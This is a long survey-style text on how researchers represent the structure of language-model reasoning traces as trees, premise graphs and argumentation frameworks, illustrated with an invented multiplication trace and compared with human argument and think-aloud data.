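Researchers were diagramming the structure of reasoning before reasoning models existed. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had three trained annotators write explanations for 1,840 school science questions. Each explanation is an entailment tree, in which each statement follows from the ones directly below it and the statement at the top is the answer. For example, one step derives "a mirror reflects light" from the fact that a mirror is a reflective object and the rule that reflective objects reflect light. The trees average 3.2 steps, and the largest has 17.

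The annotators who wrote the entailment trees tried to include everything a young child would need to know, so the trees contain the general rules, or warrants, that traces usually omit. The trees contain no false starts, because the annotators knew the answer before they began.

In a trace, the steps already exist and the task is to find the links. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define exactly what to look for. The premises of a step $s_i$ are a set $P_i$ of earlier steps such that

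$$F(s_i \mid P_i) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad F(s_i \mid P_i \setminus \{s_j\}) = 0 \ \text{ for every } s_j \in P_i,$$

where $F$ is 1 if a checker could verify the step from those earlier steps alone, and 0 otherwise. The set has to be complete, so that the checker needs no other steps, and minimal, so that the check fails if any member is missing. The premises of step 6 are steps 2 and 5. Without step 2 the set would be incomplete, and with step 3 it would no longer be minimal.

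The definition works less well for the rest of the invented trace. Anyone can check that 17 × 4 is 68 without reading the earlier steps, so step 5 has no premises and no link to the error it corrects. Step 8 has two minimal sets of premises, because either step 6 or step 7 is enough to verify that the answer is 408, and the definition doesn't specify which to use.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking a language model for all the premises of a step at once with asking it about each earlier step separately. On correct solutions to school mathematics problems, asking separately raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.7% to 99.0% but lowered its precision from 89.4% to 75.3%, because the model also included steps that mattered only indirectly, as step 2 does for step 8.

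When asked for all of a step's premises at once, three of the larger models found 89% to 98% of them on four sets of problems. When a model then judged each step using only its premises, rather than all the preceding text, it typically identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately. These results come from fairly short solutions by an ordinary language model. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, supplied the reference premises, although two of the researchers checked 71 of its annotations and disagreed with only four.

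*Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also links steps by dependency, but it takes the graph from reference solutions and checks how much of it a trace covers. For the invented problem, a reference graph might contain 340, 68 and 408, with links from the products to the total. The trace would get full marks because it establishes all three in a suitable order and the scheme doesn't penalise an error that the model corrects.

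This makes it possible to compare traces in different languages. Zhang and colleagues kept the problems in English but made Qwen3-4B reason in Swahili or Telugu, and its accuracy on medium-difficulty problems fell from 53.6% to 2.0%. The traces often left out intermediate results or broke the links between them. However, a graph of this kind can't show how a model got from a wrong result to a right one.

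### Trees of paragraphs

Two schemes from 2025 do represent changes of direction, using trees with large units. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a program called LCoT2Tree. A language model first summarises the trace as a numbered sketch. The program cuts the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and the model matches each piece to one or more points in the sketch. The model also labels each piece's relation to the one before it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification. A piece that moves on to a later point in the sketch goes below the previous piece in the tree, and a piece that returns to an earlier point starts a new branch.

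For the invented trace, the sketch might be "find two products, then add them". The pieces would be steps 1 to 4, steps 5 and 6, and steps 7 and 8. Each covers both points of the sketch, so each would start a new branch at the top of the tree. The tree would show that the model went back twice, but not that the second attempt reused 340 from the first.

Even so, Jiang and colleagues were able to use these trees to predict whether the final answer was right. They trained a classifier on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For QwQ-32B it averaged 74.0% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a classifier that used only the length of the trace. The difference was largest on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, where it was 14.6 points. On programming problems it was only 1.8 points. They also used the classifier to choose among ten attempts at difficult programming problems. For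 a DeepSeek model, this gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 56.9% for always choosing the shortest attempt.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a tree with a promising shape can still contain a miscalculation, so they suggest checking the content as well as the structure.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, place partial solutions in the tree instead of pieces of text. The invented trace would look roughly like this:

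```
start
└─ 340
    ├─ 340 and 78
    │   └─ 418
    └─ 340 and 68
        └─ 408
```

A second layer records the order in which the model visited these points and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. Here the model reaches 418 by calculation, backtracks to 340, calculates again to reach 408, and then verifies it.

This tree shows that both totals use 340, but only because the model calculated 340 before the two attempts diverged. If it had started with 17 × 4 = 78, the correction would branch off at the top, and 340 would appear separately in each branch.

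Zeng and colleagues calculate six measures from the two layers, including how many solutions the model tried, how often it verified something, and how much it continued after finding a correct solution. Another measure, jump distance, is the number of tree links between one attempted solution and the next. Going from 418 to 408 takes four links, two up and two down. A model that abandons its whole approach makes longer jumps than one that changes a detail.

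They used the scheme on the Game of 24, in which a player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 3, 11, 11 and 12, three models found (3 − 11/11) × 12. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to the solution, Grok 3 Mini Beta did the same and then verified it, and DeepSeek-R1 tried other combinations first. Using these measures to choose among several attempts, or among prompts, improved results on the game by 6.8% to 9.1%.

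The program's trees for this game had a similarity of 0.943 to human-made ones. That measure compares only the trees' shapes, so two trees could match perfectly but contain different calculations. On MATH-500, human judges accepted about 80% of the results as correct. Lee and colleagues also point out that no one has tested either tree scheme by having several people annotate the same traces and checking whether they agree.

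### Claim graphs for logic puzzles

Claims in a reasoning trace are easier to check when the task is a logic puzzle. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) built graphs from traces in which models solved grid puzzles such as Sudoku. Each node is a single claim, such as which number belongs in a cell, and each link means that one claim either follows from another or repeats it. A program can compare each claim with the puzzle's rules and solution, so there is little doubt about which claims are true. The links are less certain because a language model identifies them. The researchers inspected 200 inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were completely correct.

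They use the graph to measure how concentrated the reasoning is. Imagine dividing one unit of flow equally among the claims that have no premises. At each claim, the flow splits equally among the claims it leads to, until it reaches a claim that leads nowhere. If $m(v)$ is the total flow through claim $v$, its share is $p(v) = m(v)/\sum_u m(u)$. The spread of the flow is then

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

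and the efficiency of the trace is

$$\eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the graph and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that state the solution.

Steps 2 to 6 of the invented trace can serve as an example, with 408 as the only solution claim. Steps 2, 3 and 5 have no premises, so each starts with a third of the flow. Step 2 sends half of its third to each total, so each total receives half of the flow. The shares are 1/6 for each product and 1/4 for each total, which gives an efficiency of 0.013. If the model had got 17 × 4 right the first time, only three claims would remain, with shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the efficiency would be 0.054. The error and its correction therefore reduce the efficiency by about three-quarters.

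In a straight chain, where each claim leads only to the next, the same flow passes through every claim. This is the most even spread possible, so the formula gives an efficiency of exactly 0. Berdoz and colleagues describe a low spread as a sign that the reasoning follows a single path, but the formula gives higher scores to traces in which many claims converge on a few. The measure is reasonable for a grid puzzle, where one deduction often combines several clues, but it would be a poor one for a long algebraic derivation.

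On solved puzzles, efficiency had almost no correlation with trace length (−0.05) and a moderate one with the share of correct claims (0.33). Longer traces tended to have more verification relative to the reasoning that produced the solution (0.53). Length and efficiency therefore measure different things, but the correlations don't show that making a trace more concentrated would make it more accurate.

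### The fourteen relations of *ReasoningFlow*

*ReasoningFlow* starts from Mukherjee and colleagues' definition of premises and adds relations for planning, opinion and disagreement. These additions make up a large part of the graph. In the 30 traces that Lee and colleagues annotated for the first version, only 41.0% of the links ran from a premise to a conclusion.

The 2026 version has 14 relations in four groups. The examples here are invented, and some come from the trace about 17 × 24.

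| Group | Relation | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | 17 × 20 = 340 | So the total is 408 |
| Reason | execute | Let me check another way | 24 × 10 = 240 |
| Reason | restate | The user's question | We need 17 × 24 |
| Reason | elaborate-fact | There is a rule for splitting products | It is a(b + c) = ab + ac |
| Reason | exemplify | The rule is a(b + c) = ab + ac | For example, 2 × 13 = 2 × 10 + 2 × 3 |
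| Plan | proceed | 24 is awkward to multiply by | Let me split 24 |
| Plan | verify | So the total is 408 | Let me check another way |
| Plan | decompose | Let me split 24 | First, the 20 |
| Plan | backtrack | Let me split 24 | Alternatively, split 17 |
| Reflect | positive | So the total is 408 | That looks right |
| Reflect | negative | 17 × 4 = 78 | That can't be right |
| Reflect | uncertain | So the total is 418 | I'm not sure about this |
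| Validate | support | So the total is 408 | 240 and 168 make 408 |
| Validate | attack | 17 × 4 = 78 | Wait, 17 × 4 is 68 |

Some of these relations are easy to confuse. "That can't be right" expresses an opinion about step 3 without replacing it, so the relation is negative. "17 × 4 is 68" contradicts step 3 with a different result, so the relation is attack. Similarly, approving of a total is positive, and calculating it again is support.

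Every arrow points from an earlier step to a later one, so the graph can't contain a loop. An attack arrow therefore runs from the attacked step to the attacking step, the reverse of the usual direction in argument mining. A program that combined these graphs with argument mining data would have to reverse the attack arrows.

The attack relation links a mistake to its correction, as in steps 3 and 5. In a proof by contradiction, it also links an assumption to the result that refutes it, so a program looking for mistakes needs the step labels to tell these cases apart.

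The guidelines also require a support or attack link from each answer to every later answer to the same question. In the invented trace, 418 would have attack links to both later statements of 408. Step 6 would have a support link to step 8, even though step 8 only repeats it. Counting support links would therefore overestimate how often a model had independently confirmed its answer.

For the first version, Lee and colleagues gave two rules for choosing where a link starts. The linked steps must explain every pronoun and symbol in the new step, so that a reader could evaluate that step without the rest of the trace. If several earlier steps have much the same content, the annotator links from the one that a pronoun or symbol in the new step refers to, which is usually nearby. If there is no such reference, the annotator chooses the earliest.

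Labelled links also let researchers search for patterns. Lee and colleagues' search program can look for a result, a plan to verify it, and a later step that follows from the plan and supports or refutes the result. In the invented trace, it would find step 6 and the two parts of step 7. It would miss the correction in step 5 because the model writes no plan to verify before making it, but a search for attack links would find that correction.

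### Claims that come before their reasons

Left-to-right links suit calculations, where a model normally has to write a number before using it. They are less suitable when a claim comes before its premise. In the bridge example, "The bridge should stay closed" comes before "Inspectors found a crack in it last week". The infer relation runs from a premise to its result, so it would have to point backwards here, which the scheme forbids.

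The instructions for dividing a trace avoid part of the problem. A sentence that gives its conclusion before its reason stays whole, so no link between the two is needed. This doesn't help when the reason is in the next sentence.

Lee and colleagues found that traces on debate questions contain many consecutive planning steps, which often introduce minor claims. For example, "First, flag burning is a form of free speech" can serve as both a heading and a claim. If an annotator labels it as planning, its evidence counts as the execution of a plan, whereas an argument miner would call the sentence a claim and the evidence its premise. Labeling traces with *ReasoningFlow* may therefore obscure some of the argument in the traces that most resemble essays.

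### How consistently people drew the links

Lee and colleagues measured their annotators' agreement on 31 traces that an early version of QwQ-32B wrote for questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Alpha was 0.885 for step labels, across 1,657 steps, and 0.919 for links, across 122,630 pairs of steps. For each pair, the annotators chose one of the 14 relations or no link.

The annotators had all co-written the paper and worked from the same division into steps, so new annotators might agree less. Agreement might also be lower on debate questions, which the study didn't include, given the difficulty with claims that come before their reasons.

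Many disagreements about links came from disagreements about step labels. If one annotator calls a step reasoning and another calls it planning, the first will probably call the link to the next step "infer" and the second "execute", even though they agree the two steps are linked. After measuring agreement, the annotators discussed their differences and revised the guidelines, so the final version may be easier to apply than the one they tested.

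### The shape of 1,260 graphs

Lee and colleagues then used Google's Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces containing 247,700 steps. The traces came from five models that each answered 30 AIME questions, 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debate questions. Gemini's links are less reliable than the human ones, but numerous enough to show general patterns.

Steps averaged between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links for every combination of model and question type, regardless of trace length. A trace of 455 steps has 103,285 possible links, but at these averages only about 600 to 900 would exist, or less than 1%. The instructions probably contribute to this, since they call for a minimal set of earlier steps. Still, a step usually depends on few others, which is useful for anyone checking a long trace.

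Lee and colleagues calculated that about 42.6% of the links would have to be removed to make the structures projective. That is far more than the 3.4% of relations in human text that Zeldes and colleagues had to add to their trees. Zeldes and colleagues used a stricter rule for adding links, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The guidelines cause some of the crossings. If a trace contains four answers to the same question, the required link from the first to the third crosses the one from the second to the fourth. A discourse tree can also join whole groups of steps, so it might recover some of the lost links indirectly, as happened with the short argumentative texts. It could group steps 2 to 4, group steps 5 and 6, and mark a contrast between the two groups, but it would not show which number step 5 corrected.

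A tree would be inadequate even if its links could cross. A tree over $N$ steps has only $N - 1$ links, while these graphs have 1.3 to 2.0 times as many links as steps. A tree would therefore leave out at least 23% of the links at the low end of that range and at least 50% at the high end.

### How similar the models are

To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted combinations of two step labels and the relation between them, such as a reasoning step linked to a plan by "verify". They then compared the frequencies of these combinations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

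$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A result of 0 means that the two models use every combination equally often.

The divergence between two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, was 0.010. Between their non-reasoning counterparts, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, it was 0.083. For scale, suppose there were only two combinations and one model used them equally. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 0.010 would mean that the other model split them about 64 to 36, and 0.083 would mean about 87 to 13.

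Training for reasoning thus seems to have made these two models' traces more alike, although different companies developed them. Reasoning models' traces may not all be similar, however. Jiang and colleagues' classifier used the trees of the traces to tell a DeepSeek model from Grok-3-mini 93.2% of the time, partly because Grok's trees had fewer branches. The same DeepSeek model was trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and the classifier could tell those two apart only 67.9% of the time. QwQ-32B also resembled the DeepSeek models more than Grok, so Lee and colleagues may have compared an unusually similar pair.

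The type of question affected the mix of relations more than the model did. Mathematics traces contained more chains of inference, science traces more answers that confirmed earlier ones, and debate traces more sequences of plans. A parser trained only on mathematics would therefore have to handle a rather different mix of relations in other subjects.

### Which relations have a counterpart in human text

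The next table combines Lee and colleagues' comparisons with the closest matches among the human-text relations described earlier.

| *ReasoningFlow* | Argument mining | Discourse parsing |
|---|---|---|
| infer | support | cause, explanation, condition, background or summary |
| support | support | no good match over long distances |
| attack | attack | correction, in conversations |
| positive, negative, uncertain | usually none | evaluation |
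| restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | usually none | restatement or elaboration |
| execute | none | manner or enablement, in some cases |
| decompose | none | elaboration, loosely |
| proceed, verify, backtrack | none | none |

The relations that bear most directly on whether an answer is right come from argument mining. In a trace, its support relation splits into two, one for deriving a result and one for confirming it. The distinction matters because a mistake in step 2 would undermine the total in step 6, while a mistake in step 7 would only remove a confirmation of that total.

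*ReasoningFlow* combines five discourse relations into one, "infer", including cause and explanation, which GPT-5 often confused. Lee and colleagues argue that separating them would be pointless for error detection, because a checker would verify the step the same way. This is convincing for calculations, but for science questions it would sometimes help to know whether a model was describing what causes something or giving a reason to believe it.

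The relations with no counterpart all concern plans. A parser trained on human text would have had no examples of them to learn from, and no connective would help it identify "proceed".

*ReasoningFlow* also lacks some relations used for human text. It has no label for concession, which a trace on a debate question may well need, and no way to attack a link instead of a step. Suppose the invented trace continued after step 4 with "But you can't just add those two numbers". This objects to the move from the products to the total, whether or not the products are right. An annotator could attach it only to a step, most naturally step 4, so the graph would show doubt about the total but not about the method.

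## Audience, commitment and retraction

Designers of annotation schemes for human text can usually assume that the writer wants to affect a reader, stands by the finished text, and knew the conclusion before writing it. These assumptions shape what the labels and links mean, and all three are doubtful for reasoning traces.

### Who the text is for

Rhetorical Structure Theory defines many of its relations by their effect on a reader. In Mann and Thompson's definitions, the satellite in an "evidence" relation increases the reader's belief in the nucleus, and the satellite in a "motivation" relation increases the reader's desire to do something. Relations such as cause and condition depend less on persuasion, since the reader only has to recognise the connection.

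In the bridge example, the writer mentions the crack to convince readers that the bridge should stay closed. Step 2 of the invented trace, "17 × 20 = 340", has no obvious reader to convince. DeepSeek didn't grade the reasoning during training, so a convincing step received no more reward than an unconvincing one in the same attempt.

One could treat the model as its own reader, because it uses earlier steps as input when it writes the next one. The effect of a step would then be the change it makes to the later text, which researchers can test by deleting the step. But this replaces a writer's intention with a causal effect, and the two can differ. For example, "That looks right" might lead a model to stop checking, and so affect the answer, without giving any reason for that answer.

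Human readers matter somewhat too, since DeepSeek deliberately made its traces easier to read. If developers rewarded a model for reasoning that a grader approved of, the trace would have an audience in roughly the theory's sense, and persuasive steps could earn reward whether or not they were sound.

For most traces, it is safest to keep the relations that describe content, such as cause and condition, and to redefine "evidence" so that it doesn't refer to a reader. Mukherjee and colleagues already define a premise this way, by what a checker would need in order to verify a step.

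### Claims that no longer stand

Writers normally stand by every claim in a finished essay, except the objections they raise in order to answer. A trace still contains claims that the model has dropped. A program that collected every claim in the invented trace would find two totals and two values for 17 × 4.

Argument theorists have studied the same problem in conversation, where people often change their minds. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe give each participant a commitment store, an idea they took from Charles Hamblin. Asserting a statement adds it to the store, and retracting the statement removes it. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), Walton explains that one infers a commitment from what a person has said and done, and that it is not a state of mind. Someone annotating a trace can therefore record that a model is committed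 to 418 without deciding whether it believes anything.

After step 4, the model's store contains 340, 78 and 418. Step 5 replaces 78 with 68. The rules for retraction determine what happens to the other two numbers, and rules made for conversation give a strange result.

Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives the example of a dispute about skating. Peter claims that the fine skating weather is holding, citing John's report that the almanac says so. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter drops it and cites the weather reports instead. Krabbe proposes that Peter thereby withdraws the whole argument based on the almanac, so it would be pointless for Olga to question John's reliability. Peter is still committed to his claim about the weather.

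Applied literally to the trace, this rule would withdraw 340 along with 78, since they are premises of the same argument, and leave 418 in place. But 340 should stay, because the model reuses it in step 6, and 418 should be withdrawn, because it has lost its support. The rule suits Peter because he held his view before he gave any reasons for it, and he can look for better ones, whereas the model reached 418 only by adding the two products.

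Krabbe's distinction between assertions and concessions applies better to reasoning traces. Someone who asserts a statement must defend it if challenged, but someone who concedes it only lets the other side use it in an argument. The assumption that opens a proof by contradiction resembles a concession, because the model can use it without defending it, and dropping it later is not an admission of error.

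The rules also vary with the type of dialogue. Walton describes an inquiry as a joint attempt to prove something from established premises, so that nobody has to retract anything later. A mathematical trace has a similar goal, but retraction is an ordinary part of it. In Hamblin's system, a participant committed to both a statement and its negation has to give one up when the other participant points this out. A trace has no other participant to demand a retraction. *TRACE*, the paper on auditable AI agents, argues that a model working alone has no second side to test its claims. That seems too strong, since the model challenges its own product in step 5. But no rule obliges it to, and a trace can end with a contradiction still in it.

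### Separating the words from the claims

Commitment stores record what a speaker currently stands by but not how the words on the page produced those commitments. Chris Reed and Katarzyna Budzynska developed Inference Anchoring Theory to connect the two. Corneli, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Argumentation theory for mathematical argument*, describe its three components:

- transitions between utterances, such as from a question to its answer;
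- relations between the propositions expressed, such as inference or conflict;
- connections that show what a speaker does with an utterance, such as asserting or challenging.

Suppose one person says "The bridge should stay closed", another asks "Why?", and the first replies "Inspectors found a crack". The reply counts as a reason because it answers the question, even though nothing in its wording marks it as one. The theory therefore anchors the inference to the transition between the question and the reply.

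In the invented trace, step 3 would remain in the record as an utterance, and the transition from step 3 to step 5 would anchor the conflict between 78 and 68. An annotator could then end the model's commitment to 78 without altering the record of what it wrote. But the annotator would have to label the connections carefully. *VIANA* (2019), an annotation tool based on the theory, initially marks every utterance as "asserting", which would be wrong for the many steps that announce plans.

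Corneli and colleagues adapted the theory to mathematics, partly by studying online discussions in which volunteers solved olympiad problems together. They left out transitions because they had no detailed account of the norms of mathematical dialogue, and connected each contribution directly to the content it concerns. Their nine labels for contributions include "assert", "challenge", "retract", "suggest" and "judge". Suggesting a strategy resembles planning in *ReasoningFlow*, and judging resembles reflection, but "retract" has no exact equivalent there. For example, a model that wrote "Let's set 418 aside for now" would retract the total without calling it wrong or replacing it.

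These discussions seem more like traces than essays do, but they were difficult to label. The hardest distinction was between calling an idea useful and suggesting it as a goal, which could depend on how polite the speaker was being. Corneli and colleagues designed the scheme to allow multiple interpretations and did not aim for perfect agreement, which makes it less suitable for training a parser.

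### Working out which claims survive

If two claims conflict, someone has to decide which one to accept. In 1995, Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to do this using only a list of arguments and the attacks between them, without considering the arguments' content.

A cautious version accepts only the grounded set, which Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, define by repeated rounds:

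$$E_0 = \varnothing, \qquad E_{k+1} = \{a : \text{for every attacker } b \text{ of } a, \text{ some member of } E_k \text{ attacks } b\}.$$

Arguments that nothing attacks are accepted in the first round. Each later round accepts the arguments defended by those already accepted, and the process stops when a round changes nothing. In the library essay, the argument that the extra cost is small attacks the objection about the budget, which attacks the proposal to open on Sundays. Nothing attacks the argument about the small cost, so it is accepted first. It defends the proposal, which is accepted second, and the objection is rejected. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) tests models on puzzles with the same structure, in which witnesses accuse one another of lying. In a single chain of attacks, the argument that nothing attacks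 is accepted, the next is rejected, and the rest continue to alternate.

For the invented trace, let A be "the total is 418", B "17 × 4 is 68" and C "the total is 408". B attacks A, because 418 depends on a different value for 17 × 4. A and C attack each other, because the total can't be both.

| Round | Accepted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Nothing attacks B |
| 2 | B, C | B attacks A, the only attacker of C |
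| 3 | B, C | A cannot enter, because nothing attacks B |

The grounded set is B and C, which is the right reading of the trace.

However, this leaves out step 3. Let D be "17 × 4 = 78". B and D contradict, so they attack each other. Every argument now has an attacker, so none enters in the first round and the grounded set is empty. The method accepts neither B nor D, although anyone can check which product is right. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that mutual attacks can have undesired effects on the grounded set.

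A less cautious version looks for the largest sets of arguments that don't attack one another and that counter every attack from outside. There are three here: one with 68 and 408, one with 78 and 418, and one with 78 and 408. The last makes no sense, since 340 and 78 don't add up to 408. The method allows it because the graph contains only attacks and has no link showing that 408 depends on 68.

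A simple way to settle the conflict is to delete every attack from an earlier step on a later one, so that later statements take precedence. Nothing then attacks B or C, so the grounded set is again 68 and 408. But suppose a model writes that 17 × 4 is 68 and the total is 408, and then continues "Wait, 17 × 4 is 78, so the total is 418". The same rule would now accept 78 and 418, because it favors the later statement even when the model's correction is wrong.

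*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a program for checking conversations. The program records each participant's commitments, the attacks between claims, and the earlier claims that each claim rests on. When someone revises a claim, the program keeps the original on record but no longer treats it as in good standing, and can find everything that depended on it. In the invented trace, it would mark 78 as abandoned, flag 418 and leave 340 alone, which the skating rule failed to do.

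In one test of this program, 35–40% of the facts in a long list were later replaced, and five language models had to answer questions about the current values. For questions that needed one fact, the program raised accuracy from 0.46–0.95, depending on the model, to 0.94–0.98. The newest value was correct by definition in this test, so a rule favouring later statements always chose correctly, but later statements in a reasoning trace can be wrong.

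Han and colleagues settle conflicts by credibility instead. A model scores each item, and the more credible item attacks the less credible one. They designed the method to check facts against retrieved web pages and other sources. In all six settings they tested, a version that filtered out rejected evidence was more accurate than a model that answered directly from everything retrieved. A good scorer would rate 68 above 78, whichever came first. But if the two had equal scores, neither would attack the other, and both could enter the grounded set. For simple arithmetic, the scorer would also have to identify the correct number, and the graph would only show how that choice affects the totals.

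These methods can find an error only if something in the record contradicts it. If the invented trace had ended at step 4, it would contain no attacks, and the grounded set would include 78 and 418.

### An answer found on the way

Essay writers can state their conclusion in the introduction because they have already reached it, but a model may start writing out a calculation before it has reached any answer. When the model wrote "17 × 20 = 340", the trace did not yet contain a total to argue for. The link from step 2 to step 6 therefore shows that 408 depends on 340, not that the model offered 340 as a reason for believing 408.

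Some human texts follow the same order. Corneli and colleagues analysed a lecture in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked for the 500th digit of $(\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})^{2012}$. The solution starts by wondering whether the problem would be easier with simpler numbers, and then whether this number might be close to one that is easy to compute. Squaring provides the clue:

$$(\sqrt{2}+\sqrt{3})^2 + (\sqrt{3}-\sqrt{2})^2 = 10.$$

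The corresponding sum with 2012th powers is also an integer, and its second term is tiny, so the original number is just below an integer and its decimal places begin with a long run of nines. The possible answer "9" first appears here, and Gowers then confirms that the second term is less than $0.1^{503}$, which is small enough.

Gowers surely knew the answer before the lecture, so a text can follow the order of a discovery even when its author already knows the answer. The same caution applies to traces. Hwang and colleagues found that a model sometimes writes "wait" after it could already give the right answer. On a debate question, a model may also settle on a position early and spend the rest of the trace defending it, as an essay writer might. A parser should label each answer where it appears, without assuming when the model reached it.

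### Comparing traces with people thinking aloud

Transcripts from think-aloud studies, in which participants say whatever comes to mind as they work on a problem, avoid several of these mismatches. Participants usually don't know the answer at the start, and the transcripts include ideas they later drop. They still have an audience of sorts, since the researchers ask them to keep talking.

Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24. A program transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned 4,947 usable attempts into graphs. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each link is an operation the person considered. These graphs resemble the trees that Zeng and colleagues drew from models' traces on the same game, so the two could be compared directly, although Wurgaft and colleagues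 studied only people.

Participants tried more operations in the attempts they failed. They worked backwards from 24 in only 9.0% of attempts, but they succeeded more often when they set one such subgoal (65%) than when they set none (53%). Speaking made them slower: they took 125 seconds on average, compared with 118 for people who didn't have to speak. It may also have made them slightly less successful (49% compared with 53%), but it didn't noticeably change which problems were hard.

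Speech is also an incomplete record of reasoning. The researchers discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task. Even in a usable transcript, a remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" could not be added to the graph because it doesn't specify a particular operation. *ReasoningFlow* could at least record it as a step.

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from people with 450 traces from fifteen models on the same 30 problems, which ranged from word problems to open-ended ones. GPT-4.1 scored each text for 28 elements of reasoning, from 0 for absent to 2 for clearly present. After an adjustment for length, 25 of the 28 were more common in the models' traces. People more often commented on their own abilities and circumstances.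 Some of the difference may arise because people thinking aloud tend not to mention steps they have practised well.

The clearest difference was in failed attempts. The table gives average length-adjusted scores for logical coherence (roughly, freedom from contradiction) and verification.

| | Coherence, right answers | Coherence, wrong answers | Verification, right answers | Verification, wrong answers |
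|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.81 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Models | 1.94 | 1.76 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

People's reasoning usually became less coherent when they failed, but the models' failed traces were nearly as coherent as their successful ones. This is a problem for any method that relies on contradictions, including Dung's, because a wrong trace may contain none. In the models' traces, a lack of checking was a better sign of failure than incoherence. GPT-4.1 may have mistaken hesitant speech for incoherent reasoning, which would exaggerate the difference between people and models if people speak more hesitantly when they are stuck.

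Asking a model to imitate a struggling student doesn't remove the difference. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks that ten students made while solving chemistry problems. They gave GPT-4.1 a student's previous remark and asked it to continue as a novice would. They measured coherence as the similarity in meaning between each continuation and what came before it, with a maximum score of 1. The model's continuations scored 0.22 higher than the students' own. When the model also received the problem and the tutor's feedback, the gap grew to 0.44. In one case, a student had said only "Two atoms", and the model responded by reconstructing the whole problem and giving a solution in several steps.

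This measure gives higher scores to long continuations that repeat the wording of the problem, so part of the gap may reflect length rather than better-connected reasoning. GPT-4.1 is also not a reasoning model, and it was imitating someone else rather than solving the problem for itself. Real reasoning traces look more like speech than these imitations do because they contain phrases such as "wait" and "let me check". But Li and colleagues' results suggest that the resemblance is weakest when the reasoning fails, which is when a reader most needs the text to show the failure.

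## Argument schemes and unstated premises

If a failed trace can be nearly as coherent as a successful one, a reader may find no contradiction in it and will need objections from outside the trace. Argument schemes are one source, because each scheme comes with questions to ask about arguments of its kind.

### Schemes and critical questions

An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that makes a conclusion plausible without proving it. Such reasoning is called defeasible because new information can defeat the conclusion even if every premise is true. *Argumentation Schemes* (Walton, Reed and Macagno, 2008) describes about sixty schemes, or 96 counting subtypes. Each scheme has critical questions about where that kind of argument tends to fail.

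*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who went without sunscreen yesterday, came to no harm, and concludes that a friend doesn't need it today. This is an argument from analogy, so the critical questions are about whether the two cases are alike, such as whether the weather will be similar and whether the two people have similar skin.

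The argument from expert opinion has this form:

- Source E is an expert in a field that includes statement A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A is plausibly true.

Suppose a trace about preventing colds contains this invented step:

> Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and he said that large doses of vitamin C prevent colds. So they probably do.

In *Media Argumentation*, Walton lists six critical questions for this scheme. The table applies them to the step.

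| Critical question | Answer for Pauling |
|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is the source as an expert? | Very credible, as a chemist |
| Field: is the source an expert in the right field? | Doubtful, since the prize was for work on chemical bonds |
| Opinion: what did the source say that implies the conclusion? | Pauling argued for it in a book in 1970 |
| Trustworthiness: is the source personally reliable? | Pauling campaigned for vitamin C, which is a reason for some caution |
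| Consistency: do other experts agree? | Most medical researchers do not |
| Backup evidence: is the claim based on evidence? | Some early trials seemed to support it, but later ones found that regular doses don't prevent colds in most people |

Both stated premises are true and the step contains no contradiction, but the argument fails the questions about field, consistency and evidence. *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* points out that, however many questions one adds, the scheme still assumes that an expert's judgment counts as evidence.

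The opinion question is especially important in a trace because a language model can attribute a statement to someone who never made it. Models also state many facts without naming a source. If the step had said only "Large doses of vitamin C prevent colds", *ReasoningFlow* would label it a fact, and there would be no expert to ask about. Looking up the claim would then normally be more useful than treating the model as the expert and asking how accurate it usually is on medical questions.

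### Which steps need a scheme

Schemes are most useful where a conclusion can only be plausible, as in practical advice, ethical judgments and the weighing of evidence. They add little to arithmetic, because anyone who doubts that 17 × 4 is 68 can multiply the numbers again instead of working through a list of questions.

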